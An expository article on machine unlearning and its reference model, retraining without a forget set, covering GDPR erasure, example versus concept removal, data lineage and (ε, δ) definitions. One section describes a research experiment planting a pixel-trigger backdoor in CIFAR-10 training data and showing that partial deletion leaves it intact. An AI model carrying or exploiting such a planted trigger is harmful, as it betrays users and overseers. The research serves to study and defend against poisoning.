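# Specifying a model's behavior by reference to a model never trained on certain data

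## What it means to specify a model by training it did not have

A machine-learning model learns its behavior from its training data, so some specifications require it to behave as a hypothetical model would have behaved after different training, usually training with certain data left out. That hypothetical model is the reference model. Machine unlearning, influence functions, differential privacy and some methods for removing bias all rely on one.

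*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), by the French data protection authority, CNIL, describes a case that shows the need for a reference model. An AI model that helps insurance companies was trained on real claims. One claimant discovers that the model reveals the financial settlement of the claim in reply to certain questions, and asks for erasure. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organization responsible for the model must in principle offer a solution. Deleting the claimant's file from the training data does not change the trained model, whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The file has no separate location in the weights either, because every record's contribution is spread across them. The claimant can sensibly ask for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained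 on the file.

### Notation

Let D be a training dataset. A training procedure A turns D into a model, and it includes everything about the training apart from the data, such as the type of network, the number of steps, and the order of the stages. Most training is partly random. A seed s, a number that starts the random number generator, fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The finished model is A(D, s).

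Training on the same data with a different seed gives a different model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each training run as one draw from a probability distribution over models. A(D), written without a seed, stands for that distribution. Retraining noise means the differences between models trained on the same data with different seeds.

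The forget set S is the part of D whose effect someone wants removed. In the insurance case, it contains one file. The rest, D∖S ("D without S"), is the retain set, and the reference model is A(D∖S, s). Retrain equivalence requires a modified model to behave like one retrained from scratch on the retain set. Formal definitions, many of them modeled on differential privacy, specify how closely it must do so. The forget set must also be defined carefully, because a request may concern only the examples on a list or every example that carries a certain concept.

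The four uses look like this in the same notation:

- Unlearning starts from A(D, s) and changes it until it behaves like a model from A(D∖S).
- Influence is the gap between the output of A(D) and the output of A(D∖S). An influence function predicts that gap from gradients, the slopes that training follows, without retraining.
- Differential privacy is a property of the procedure A. It bounds the gap between A(D) and A(D∖S) in advance, for every choice of a single record as S.
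- Debiasing, in the versions that matter here, takes as its reference A(D′), where D′ is the dataset without its biased examples or with those examples altered.

In most of these uses, nobody has the reference model. Anyone who had trained A(D∖S, s) could deploy it instead of modifying the old model. The exceptions are mainly research experiments on models small enough to retrain.

### Why anyone would want such a target

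With a reference model, the person writing the specification doesn't have to list the right answers. Nobody could write down how the insurance model should reply to every question about every similar claim, but the reference model determines all of those replies, including the ones nobody thought of. It also determines what the modified model may keep. If a newspaper article in the retain set reports the same settlement, the reference model may be able to state the figure, and the modified model is then allowed to state it too. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, make the general point that removal concerns only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. A model that refused every question about insurance claims would not reveal the settlement figure, but it would fail the specification because the reference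 model would answer many of those questions.

A direct description of what a model should forget soon leaves cases undecided. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask whether "forget harmful behavior" covers only step-by-step bomb-making instructions or also the chemistry relevant to them. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Someone has to settle each of these questions by policy. With a listed forget set and a fixed training procedure, the answer is whatever the retrained model would do, and Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for that case. Their argument is persuasive when the list comes from outside, as it does with one person's records. It is less persuasive when the developer must draw up the list, because the developer then makes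 the policy choice by choosing S.

Deletion rights fit well with the goal of matching a model never trained on the deleted data. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, and Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, report that full retraining on corrected data is widely considered the most compliant way to honor it in a trained model. They cite a legal argument that Article 17 lets people demand retraining, since it is the only method with a proven guarantee. CNIL also calls retraining the most effective remedy, but weighs its cost against the harm to the person. In its example of a public figure who asks to be erased from a large language model, the developer may in principle refuse. Where retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the system's outputs, which leaves the data in the model. The organization has one month to respond to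 a request, and this can be extended by two months.

Safety is the other large source of demand. A developer may want a model that cannot help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and can describe it as a model whose training contained no such material. Triantafillou and colleagues list this use alongside the removal of toxic language, biases, backdoors and copyrighted books. Developers may prefer this to training a model to refuse, because a model that never learned something cannot reveal it when a user rephrases the question. Yoon and colleagues point out that if a model only refuses, a paraphrase or a little further training can often bring back the supposedly forgotten content.

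Cao and Yang introduced the idea to machine learning under the name "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They wanted systems to run "as if the data had never existed", and they measured success by the share of test inputs on which the modified system and a retrained one gave the same prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct.

### A worked example

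Suppose a model outputs the mean of its training data, which is the four numbers 4, 6, 8 and 22. Its output is 10. If the forget set is the 22, the reference model outputs the mean of 4, 6 and 8, which is 6, so the influence of the 22 is 10 − 6 = 4.

Removing a number from an average is easy if the sum and count were stored. If the sum is 40 and the count is 4, removing 22 leaves a sum of 18 and a count of 3, so the new average is 6. This result is exact and doesn't require the remaining records. Cao and Yang used the same idea. They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depended on the data only through a small number of sums, then subtracted the unwanted example's contribution from each. Their method could remove an example from a detector of malicious JavaScript in under a second, while retraining the detector took more than a day. Neural networks have no such shortcut. Each training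 step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so removing an example changes the step that used it and every step after it.

The 6 is correct only because the reference model outputs it. Suppose the four numbers came from a population whose true mean is 10. Deleting the 22 would then make the model less accurate, but 6 would still be the target.

A different problem with the same number can call for a different reference. If the 22 is a typing error for 2.2, someone correcting the model could drop the entry and aim for 6, or fix it and aim for 5.05, the mean of 4, 6, 8 and 2.2. Either result could be called a model "without the bad data", so that phrase alone is ambiguous.

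Now let the forget set be the 6. The mean of the other three numbers is 11.33, so removing the 6 raises the output by 1.33. Suppose also that training is random, and that each seed adds normally distributed noise to the output, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An experimenter trains one model on all four numbers and another on the remaining three, then subtracts one output from the other. Because both outputs are noisy, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.41, which is larger than the 1.33 shift being measured. The difference will have the wrong sign about one time in six. If the forget set is the 22 instead, the shift is 4, and the sign is wrong about once in 400 tries.

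Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write a retrained model's output as its mean over seeds plus noise, and averaging over R seeds divides the variance of the noise by R. With ten runs on each dataset, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.45, a third of the shift. This takes negligible compute when the model is a mean of four numbers, but a large language model would need twenty full trainings to measure the effect of one deletion.

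Real models can be more or less noisy than the toy model. Vary and colleagues retrained models on many random subsets of their training data and divided the variance from the seed by the variance from the choice of subset. The typical ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Those experiments left out many examples at a time, and noise is a bigger problem when only one is removed. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that the effect of removing one training image was often smaller than the noise. Their training sets had only 150 and 500 images, and one image would presumably matter even less in a dataset of millions.

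### Three questions

Anyone who has to write, meet or check such a specification needs to know whether the reference is well defined, can be estimated and is stable.

A reference is well defined if the specification fixes the changed dataset, the training procedure, and whether the comparison is with one particular run or with the whole distribution of runs. People often leave the last one unspecified. *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on tracing outputs to training data, distinguishes what a newly trained model would do without an example from what that example did to a specific model. In the toy case, the answer to the first question is 11.33 plus fresh noise, while answering the second requires keeping the original noise. This takes some care with a real network, because using the same seed on a shorter dataset can change the order of the examples. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping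 the example in the dataset and giving it zero weight. Cao and Yang used a looser standard, accepting a match with any one of the possible retrained systems.

The training procedure can be just as hard to specify, because developers now train models in stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports on models that went through the same training stages in different orders, followed by unlearning. The resulting loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% depending on the order. The paper also shows theoretically that an unlearning method cannot reach retrain equivalence for every possible training history if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set and takes no account of the order of the stages.

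A reference model can be estimated if someone can work out its outputs without training it, to within a known error and with less computation than training would take. For the toy model, the stored sums give these outputs exactly. Influence functions give approximate outputs, and researchers have applied them to language models with 52 billion parameters. However, their textbook derivation assumes that training finds a single best set of weights, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues call unrealistic for deep learning. When retraining is infeasible, Yoon and colleagues would accept a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the forget set entered training, provided that the user states what it does and does not approximate.

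A reference is stable if changing the random seed would not change the verdict on a model. This requires the gap between A(D) and A(D∖S), on the outputs that matter, to be large compared with the retraining noise. In the toy model, the gap from removing the 22 is large enough on a single run, but the gap from removing the 6 is not. Noise also makes it hard to detect when someone has failed to remove the data, whether deliberately or not. Someone asked to remove the 6 could leave the toy model unchanged, and its output of 10 would look like an ordinary draw from reference models centered on 11.33.

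## Deciding which training the reference model lacks

Suppose the developer of a language model agrees to make it behave "as if never trained on this textbook", an introduction to organic chemistry. The phrase doesn't determine a single reference model until the developer makes several more decisions. Other books in the training data teach the same reactions, and some websites copy whole pages of this one. An earlier model may have written practice questions from the textbook's chapters, and the developer may have trained on those questions too. The developer has to decide which of these the reference model also lacks. Removing text also shortens the training run, so the developer has to decide whether to put something in its place.

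### Listed examples or everything like them

A forget set can contain everything that must be removed, or only a sample of it. Triantafillou and colleagues base two definitions on this difference. Let B be a behavior or concept, and let S_full be the set of all examples in D that exhibit B. The developer is given a forget set S, which is part or all of S_full.

- Example removal has A(D∖S) as its reference. Triantafillou and colleagues call this "untraining".
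- Concept removal has A(D∖S_full) as its reference. They would keep the word "unlearning" for this.

In both cases the developer starts with the same trained model, S and D, and only the target differs. The two targets are the same when S already contains every example of B.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. For example removal, the reference is a model retrained without those three shapes. It still gets the two circles right, because several other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong, because few stars remain. For concept removal, the behavior to remove is "being a circle or a star", so the reference model has never trained on either shape. Triantafillou and colleagues assume that this model gets every circle and star wrong and every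 other shape right.

The circles and the star differ in how much the model memorized them. Feldman's memorization score, which the paper adopts, is the probability that a model trained on D gives an example its recorded label, minus the same probability for a model trained on D without that example. If the probabilities are 98% and 95%, the score is 0.03, so training on the example barely changes how the model labels it. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that if a forget set contains only examples with very low scores, example removal requires leaving the model as it is, while concept removal may require a large change. This conclusion can fail when the forget set contains duplicates. If D contains two copies of a rare passage, each has a score near zero because a model trained without one can still learn the passage from the other, but removing both can erase the passage from the model.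 A developer should therefore ask how removing the whole forget set would change the model, especially if the set includes a textbook that may appear in the data several times.

Knowing S is not enough to identify S_full. The two circles and the star could be a sample of "circles and stars", of "small shapes" or of "shapes drawn in the left half of the page", and each reading gives a different reference model. The textbook could likewise be a sample of organic chemistry, of one publisher's books or of worked exercises in any subject. Even when the concept is named, some cases are unclear. If a detective novel contains one accurate paragraph on making a poison, someone must decide whether to remove the paragraph, the novel or neither. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that S alone does not determine the behavior, and they exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in images, which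 may come from so many kinds of example that there is no natural subset to remove.

Sometimes the forget set was never in the training data. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) describes cases in which a developer has only a rough description of the unwanted material and has a language model write the forget examples. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) argues that text from the model being modified is a better substitute for the missing originals than text from a stronger model, because the stronger model learned from different data. If none of the generated text appears in D, then D∖S is D, and the reference for example removal is the original training. Only concept removal then gives the developer a different target.

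### When someone has found only part of the data

An incomplete list can cause problems, as an experiment with corrupted training data shows. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) altered 500 images in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They whitened a few pixels in the bottom-right corner of each image and relabeled all 500 as the same class. A network trained on such data learns a backdoor, meaning that it assigns this class to any image with the white pixels. The researchers then deleted only some of the altered images, as if the rest had not been found, and retrained the network from scratch.

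Retraining did not improve accuracy on images with the white pixels when the researchers had found less than 80% of the altered images. At 80%, 100 altered images remain, which is 0.2% of the dataset. Further experiments gave similar results when the researchers altered only 0.2% of the data to begin with, so that many altered images can apparently sustain the backdoor. Example removal tries to match the result of retraining on D∖S, so a method that matched it perfectly would also preserve the backdoor.

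The damage depends on the kind of corruption. In another test, the researchers swapped the labels on half of the cats and half of the dogs, and retraining helped steadily more as they found more of the swapped labels.

One existing method, selective synaptic dampening, did generalize from a small sample. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the remaining data. With only 10% of the altered images found, it restored accuracy on images with the white pixels. In that backdoor test, it also lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by about nine percentage points on average. It did not help with the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues attributed its success on the backdoor to a few weights that were up to about 800 times as important to the backdoor images as to the rest. For the swapped labels the ratio stayed below 200, so the method had no small group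 of weights to shrink.

Finding the rest of S_full from a sample is a statistical problem, and more computing power may not solve it. Goel and colleagues point to results in learning theory suggesting that the task may be impossible when the sample is small and the corruption is subtle. They could measure success in their own experiments only because they had planted the corruption and knew where all of it was. A developer who finds a few bad examples in web data doesn't know where the rest are, and so can't measure success the same way.

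### Policy and derived abilities

Yoon and colleagues use the word "unlearning" only when the forget set is listed. They would give concept removal another name, such as suppression, editing or refusal, and matching tests. They regard the boundaries of a concept as a policy choice. A structured database of facts could help a developer decide which facts belong together, but whoever builds the database still chooses where a concept ends.

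Their narrow definition still covers much more than the text on the list. They use the term "derived capability" for an ability that a model plausibly gained from the forget set and can apply to new material. In their main example, a developer improves a model's mathematics by training it, without permission, on step-by-step solutions written by another company's model, and later has to remove the solutions. If the model then refuses the questions in that dataset, it may pass a test of recall while keeping its improved reasoning. Retrain equivalence requires it to lose the improvement, to the extent that a model trained without the solutions would lack it. A method that deliberately preserved the improvement might be useful, but it would meet a different specification.

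But if forty other organic chemistry books remain in the data, a reference model trained without the textbook can probably plan chemical syntheses almost as well, and the modified model may keep that ability. Yoon and colleagues therefore want developers to test derived abilities on new problems and compare the scores with a reference model's.

Their position gives a definite target, but the backdoor experiment shows that it can be the wrong one. They cite poisoned data as a case where removing the forget set should also remove the induced behavior, but this holds only if that set contains nearly all of the poison. Triantafillou and colleagues' concept removal has the target that a developer with a backdoored model wants, but two developers with the same S can choose different concepts, and the definition doesn't determine which is right.

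A written rule for deciding whether an example carries the concept resolves most of this disagreement. The developer might choose to remove "every passage that explains how to carry out a reaction of a carbon compound". Applying that rule to all of D produces a list of examples, so S_full becomes a forget set that satisfies Yoon and colleagues' definition. The rule is still a policy choice, but once it is chosen, retraining without those examples determines how the reference model behaves. Without such a rule, "as if never trained on organic chemistry" doesn't yet specify a reference model.

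### Removing a distribution

Deleting every example of a concept may cost more than a developer is willing to pay. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, look for a smaller set of deletions. They describe the unwanted data by a probability distribution p₁ and the data worth keeping by another, p₂. The edited dataset should have a distribution p that satisfies two conditions:

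KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much worse, on average, the second distribution predicts data from the first than the first itself does. A large α therefore means that p predicts the unwanted data poorly, and a small ε means that it still predicts the rest well.

Allouah and colleagues show that, for two normal distributions with the same variance, the smallest possible ε is (√α − √K)² for any α of at least K, where K is KL(p₁‖p₂). If p₁ has mean 0, p₂ has mean 2 and both have variance 1, then K is 2. A dataset with none of the unwanted data has p = p₂, which gives α = 2 and ε = 0. Requiring α = 8 moves the mean of p to 4 and raises ε to 2. A model fitted to data with this shifted mean would predict both the unwanted and the wanted data worse than a model that had never seen any unwanted data. Someone who wants "as if never trained on p₁"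 should therefore not set α above K.

Allouah and colleagues deleted part of the unwanted data and retrained. To halve a classifier's accuracy on cats, they had to delete 80% of the cat images when choosing at random, but only 50% when they started with the images least like the other classes. To halve the share of spam a filter caught, they had to delete 90% of the spam messages when choosing at random, but 75% when choosing selectively. The final version of the paper, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, instead compares selection with deleting all the unwanted data, and reports that selective deletion removes 15–82% less.

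These savings come from accepting a weaker target. A classifier that had never seen an image labeled "cat" would almost never answer "cat", so its accuracy on cats would be near zero, not half the original. The experiments also give another reason to distrust partial lists, because a toxicity detector trained on online comments still recognized profane comments about as well as before until roughly 80% of them had been removed from its training data.

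### What stays the same

Even when the forget set is settled, the training procedure A leaves choices open. For example, a developer might train on 10,000 examples for three passes in batches of 100, which takes 300 steps. If the forget set contains 2,000 of those examples, three passes over the remaining 8,000 take only 240 steps, so the reference model trains less than the original did. Keeping 300 steps means showing each remaining example 3.75 times on average, which may lead the model to memorize more of them. If the developer chooses 240 steps, they must also decide whether to compress the learning-rate schedule, which usually shrinks the updates over a run, or cut it off early.

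Filling the 2,000 empty places with other data keeps both the steps and the passes constant, but the reference model then differs by the added data as well as the missing data. Giving the forget set zero weight, as Nguyen and colleagues did with single images, preserves the order of the batches but leaves some with fewer active examples. These differences are probably negligible for one book among billions of documents, but they matter more when the forget set is a whole subject.

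Deletion can also change the balance of the remaining data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records come from a minority group, and 50 of those are erased on request. The group's share falls from 10% to about 5%, and the model may become worse for the members whose records remain. *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* reports this loss when the forget set comes mostly from one group, and proposes reweighting the remaining data before retraining. In this example, counting each of the group's 50 remaining records twice would restore its share to 10%. A model retrained with reweighting and one retrained without it both lack the deleted records, so the specification has to state which one is the reference.

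Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the size of each step. Yoon and colleagues recommend keeping them the same in the reference model, so that any difference comes from the data. But the developer may have used the removed data to choose them. If the developer tried ten settings and kept the one whose model best predicted a held-out sample that included chapters of the textbook, the book has affected A itself. The developer could instead count the search as part of A and repeat it on the retain set, which takes ten training runs instead of one. Keeping the old settings is reasonable for a single book, but harder to defend if the developer tuned the whole model on chemistry questions and now wants to remove the chemistry.

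Later datasets can include material derived from the removed text. Cao and Yang originally proposed forgetting data together with "their lineages", meaning whatever had been computed from them. Those lineages are now long. *OpenDataArena* (2025) examines open datasets for post-training, the stages that turn a model of raw text into an assistant. Most new ones rewrite, combine or filter older datasets, or collect a stronger model's outputs (distillation). *Model Maps* (2026) traces one such lineage for the open language model OLMo 3. Its developers avoided using Llama models directly because of their license, but one of its fine-tuning datasets includes prompts from an older dataset that Llama 3.1 had rewritten. OLMo 3 also trained on text generated by its predecessor, OLMo 2.

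Now suppose an earlier model was trained on the textbook and wrote 5,000 practice questions, which are also in D. The developer could delete only the book, delete the questions as well, or replace the questions with those the earlier model would have written if it had never been trained on the book. Replacing the questions comes closest to "never trained on the textbook", because the developer would presumably have generated some questions anyway. But defining the reference model this way requires a second hypothetical model.

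Yoon and colleagues let the model answer from duplicates and paraphrases in the retain set, which is sensible for text that somebody wrote independently. But a paraphrase that the developer generated from a removed book would not exist without that book. If developers were allowed to keep such paraphrases, they could evade any removal request by rewriting a text before deleting it. A better test is whether the retained text would exist if the removed text had never existed.

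Applying this test requires records. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data with differential privacy, recommends tracking which dataset each synthetic dataset came from and how it was made. If the textbook was one item in a large collection, such records show only that the questions came from the collection. The developer must then delete everything generated from the collection or accept that some questions based on the book will remain.

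### Learners that produce their own data

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives rewards and trains on the results. What it learns early affects what it does later, so removing one event from training can change all the data that follow. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways to measure the event's effect. Replay keeps the recorded later data and trains the changed learner on them. Recollection lets the changed learner act and gather new data. The two agree when the dataset is fixed, because the learner doesn't affect which data come later.

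An invented example shows that replay and recollection can disagree even on whether a piece of data raised or lowered the output. A learner plays two rounds on slot machines, and its output is the average of the payouts it has learned from. It starts on machine A and switches to machine B only if it learns from a payout below 1. In round one, A pays 0, so the learner switches, and B pays 10. The output is 5. If round one is given zero weight, the payout still happens but the learner doesn't learn from it. Under replay, the 10 from machine B stays in the record and the output becomes 10, so the first payout seems to have lowered the output by 5. Under recollection, the learner stays on A, which pays 2 in round two, and the output becomes 2, so the first payout now seems to have raised the output by 3.

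Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs even in a two-round problem with two slot machines. For small changes in an event's weight, the recollection effect equals the average replay effect plus a correction for how the change affects which later data appear. Replay leaves out this correction, and more replay does not recover it. Knowing the probability of every possible future in the original run, and how the changed learner would end up after each, is not enough to determine the recollection effect. We also need to know how the change in the learner alters those probabilities.

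Logged data are enough under stronger conditions. The learner may affect later data only through its recorded actions. This condition fails if, for instance, an engineer tests the current model before choosing its next problems and keeps no record of how the results affect the choice. The probability that the learner chose each action must also be known, and the original learner must have had some chance of producing every future that the changed learner could produce. Each logged future can then be weighted by its probability under the changed learner divided by its probability under the original one.

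Replay is a good approximation when the learning rate, which scales each update, is small and the learner never becomes nearly certain of an action. In Rege's slot-machine model, the bound on the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the bound to a quarter. Rege also defines an intermediate target, in which the later data can respond for a limited number of rounds before data collection returns to its original pattern. These results are theorems about small formal models, and the gap has yet to be measured in language model training.

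The distinction applies to the textbook if the developer later trained the model by reinforcement learning on chemistry problems. The logged solutions came from a model trained on the book, so replaying them leaves data derived from the book in the reference model's training, much as keeping the practice questions would. Recollecting them means having a model that wasn't trained on the book attempt the problems. If an automatic grader scored every solution, the log could in principle be reweighted instead. But the weights multiply over thousands of steps, so a few logged trajectories could easily dominate the estimate.

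### A checklist for the textbook

The answers depend on why someone wants the book removed. The table compares a publisher that wants its book removed with a developer that wants the model to lack knowledge of the subject.

| Choice | The publisher's request | The developer's aim |
|---|---|---|
| What goes | Every copy and excerpt of the book | Every passage that a written rule classifies as organic chemistry |
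| Other sources of the same facts | Stay | Go if the rule covers them |
| Text generated from the book | Goes, as far as records can identify it | Goes if the rule covers it |
| Empty places in training | Stay empty, with the same number of passes | Filled with other science text, with the same number of steps |
| Hyperparameters | Stay the same | Chosen again if the first search used chemistry questions |
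| Order of training stages | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Reinforcement learning on chemistry problems | The model without the book writes new solutions | Left out, since the problems are themselves organic chemistry |

Other answers are defensible, particularly on the empty places and the hyperparameters. With the publisher's column filled in, "as if never trained on this textbook" is specific enough for another engineer to follow. The engineer would remove all copies of the book and all text known to come from it, train for the same number of passes in the same order with the same settings, and let the resulting model produce its own data in reinforcement learning.

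## Deciding what must match the reference

An engineer who follows the publisher's column can train a reference model for the textbook. The specification must still state what the modified model should match. This could be the reference model's weights, its outputs on certain inputs, or the probability distribution of models retrained with different random seeds.

### Weights, outputs and distributions

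Comparing weights directly is too strict, because different weights can give the same behavior. Swapping two units inside a network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights without changing any output. The comparison is also too lenient, since nearly identical weights can still reveal the removed data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model in which each feature occurs in only one training record. If training starts from zero, a feature's weight stays at exactly zero unless its record is in the data. Removing a record by shrinking its weight to 0.001 gives a model very close to one retrained without the record, but anyone who inspects the weights can tell that the record was there.

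Small differences in weights can also grow during unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* proves this for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, so their weights differ slightly. Both then unlearn by gradient ascent, taking steps that increase their error on the forget set. The gap between the models grows exponentially with the number of steps. Once it exceeds twice the permitted distance from the reference, no single reference can be close enough to both. Giving each order its own reference only postpones the failure, because the gap keeps growing while the references stay a fixed distance apart.

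Outputs are easier to compare. The insurance company could ask the modified model and a retrained one a thousand questions about claims, but matching answers wouldn't show whether the models match on other questions. Someone must also decide what counts as a match. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argue that this depends on the purpose. For privacy, they want the error on the forget set to equal a retrained model's, because unusually high error on a record can reveal that someone removed it. For removing bias, they want the error on the forget set to be as high as possible. This second goal is no longer to match the reference model, since a model retrained without the biased examples would probably still give some of them their recorded labels.

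Matching a distribution means matching how often each outcome occurs across training runs. If 1% of retrained models would state the settlement figure by a lucky guess, about 1% of modified models may state it too. But this requirement applies to a removal method used many times, so nobody can confirm it by examining one model.

The specification also has to say which parts of a system it covers. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) distinguishes a requirement on everything the company stores from a weaker one on the published model alone. Under the weaker requirement, the company may keep a secret copy that still contains traces of a deleted record, as long as it adds enough noise before publishing. The weaker requirement allowed Neel and colleagues to design more efficient deletion methods. It would protect the claimant from a customer who queries the insurance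 model, but not from a thief who copies the company's servers.

### This run or any run

Suppose the toy model's noise was −0.5, so training on 4, 6, 8 and 22 gave 9.5. Without the 6, the same run would have given 10.83, while a new run would give 11.33 plus newly drawn noise.

The first figure describes one particular model. To find out whether the claimant's file caused the deployed insurance model to reveal the settlement amount, an investigator needs to compare that run with the same run minus the file. The distribution describes what training usually does, such as how likely a company that never had the file would be to end up with a model that reveals the amount. The two results can differ. Suppose 40% of models trained with the file reveal the amount and 2% of those trained without it do. The file makes disclosure much more likely, but the deployed model may still come from one of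 the rare seeds that would have led it to reveal the amount without the file. For a deletion request, the distribution seems the better reference, because the claimant has no interest in which starting weights the company happened to draw.

The single-run question also depends on what "the same seed" means once the data change. Suppose a seed puts six records into three batches: c and a, then f and b, then e and d. If someone deletes a, there are at least three ways to keep the seed:

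- Leave a gap. The batches are c alone, then f and b, then e and d.
- Close the gap. The batches are c and f, then b and e, then d alone.
- Give the seed to the generator again with five records. The new order may have nothing in common with the old one.

Only leaving a gap preserves the later batches. Closing the gap or reshuffling changes which records are batched together and may also change later random choices. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, note that even minor changes in the data can lead a deep network's training to a qualitatively different solution, so these options may produce quite different models. The distribution of models over random orders is less sensitive to the choice. Deleting one record from a uniformly random order leaves a uniformly random order of the others, so closing the gap and reshuffling give the same distribution. Leaving a gap gives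 a slightly different one because one batch is short.

For some simple algorithms, a developer can check exactly whether deleting a point would have changed the original run. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) does this for k-means, which sorts data into k clusters. The algorithm picks starting centers at random from the data, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats. The paper's version rounds the centers to a grid and saves the random choices and intermediate results. When a deletion request arrives, it checks whether any rounded center would have been different without the point. One point barely shifts a large average, so the rounded centers usually stay the same and can be kept. If any would have changed, the method retrains from scratch. It also retrains if the deleted point was a starting center, because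 the original run cannot be repeated without that point.

### The (ε, δ) definition of unlearning

Ginart and colleagues defined deletion as giving the modified model the same distribution as one retrained without the deleted data. They also sketched an approximate version that limits how much likelier any outcome can be after deletion than after retraining. The limit is one-way, so retraining could sometimes produce outcomes that deletion never does. Guo and colleagues set limits in both directions and added a small allowance for failure. Neel and colleagues extended the definition to long sequences of additions and deletions.

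Let M be a removal method that receives the trained model, the dataset and the forget set. M is an (ε, δ)-unlearning method for the training procedure A if, for every dataset D, every permitted forget set S and every set T of possible models,

Pr[M(A(D), D, S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ T] + δ

and

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(A(D), D, S) ∈ T] + δ.

T can be any group of models, such as those that state the claimant's settlement figure. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so if 1% of retrained models state the figure, at most about 1.1% plus δ of modified models may do so. The second inequality limits the opposite failure, in which removing the data also eliminates something that retrained models sometimes do. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical.

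ε is easier to judge as a guessing problem. Someone sees one model, which is equally likely to come from removal or from retraining, and guesses which process produced it. If δ is zero, the best guesser is right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 95% for ε = 3.

δ is the amount of probability that may escape this limit. Suppose a company retrains properly for a random 99% of requests and leaves the model unchanged for the rest. Its method satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. After a million requests, it would have ignored about 10,000 people. A sensible δ is therefore much smaller than one divided by the expected number of requests.

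Noise makes the definition easier to satisfy. If a developer left the toy model unchanged when asked to delete the 6, both inequalities would hold with ε = 1 and a δ of about 0.25. Ignoring a request to delete the 22 would require a δ of about 0.93. If the noise had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the δ for the 22 would fall to about 0.001, but the model's output would be nearly useless. So the definition needs an accuracy requirement too. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) combines the two in "deletion capacity", the largest number of examples a method can unlearn while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best achievable.

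Sekhari and colleagues also changed the reference to the result of training on D∖S and then running M with an empty deletion request. They did so because the earlier definition forces developers to add noise during training even if no request ever comes, whereas the new one lets M add the noise. But the reference model has now also passed through M. As a result, a method that discards its input and always returns the same fixed weights satisfies both inequalities with ε = δ = 0, and only the accuracy requirement excludes it.

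Ginart and colleagues' basic definition also assumes that requests do not depend on the trained model. The request in CNIL's example does, because the claimant asked for erasure after seeing the model reveal the settlement. Ginart and colleagues give a "robust" definition for requests from someone who knows the model, but one of their own methods fails it. That method divides the data at random into parts and clusters each part separately. If someone who can see the division deletes only from the first part, that part becomes smaller than a random division would make it, and the result no longer has the right distribution. The rounding method meets the robust definition, although someone who always deletes a starting center can force a full retraining every time.

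Even a perfect match with the reference doesn't protect a deleted record from someone who sees the model both before and after the deletion. If the noiseless toy model outputs 10 for four numbers and then 6 for three, the deleted number must be 4 × 10 − 3 × 6 = 22. Neel and colleagues point out that standard deletion guarantees don't cover this situation. Their own method adds fresh noise to every published model, which limits what someone can learn by comparing the two.

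### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can define unlearning by looking at weights alone. They start from the fact that, in each step of neural network training, a batch of examples affects the weights only through its average gradient. Different batches can have the same average, just as the numbers 4, 6, 8 and 22 average 10 and so do 4, 4 and 22, which do not include the 6.

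A training history that uses an unwanted record may therefore have a counterpart that passes through the same weights at every step, using batches that never contain the record. If so, the final weights can arise both with and without the record. A definition that counts a model as unlearned when its weights could have come from training without the record would then count the original model as unlearned before anyone has changed it, so the same model would be both unlearned and not unlearned.

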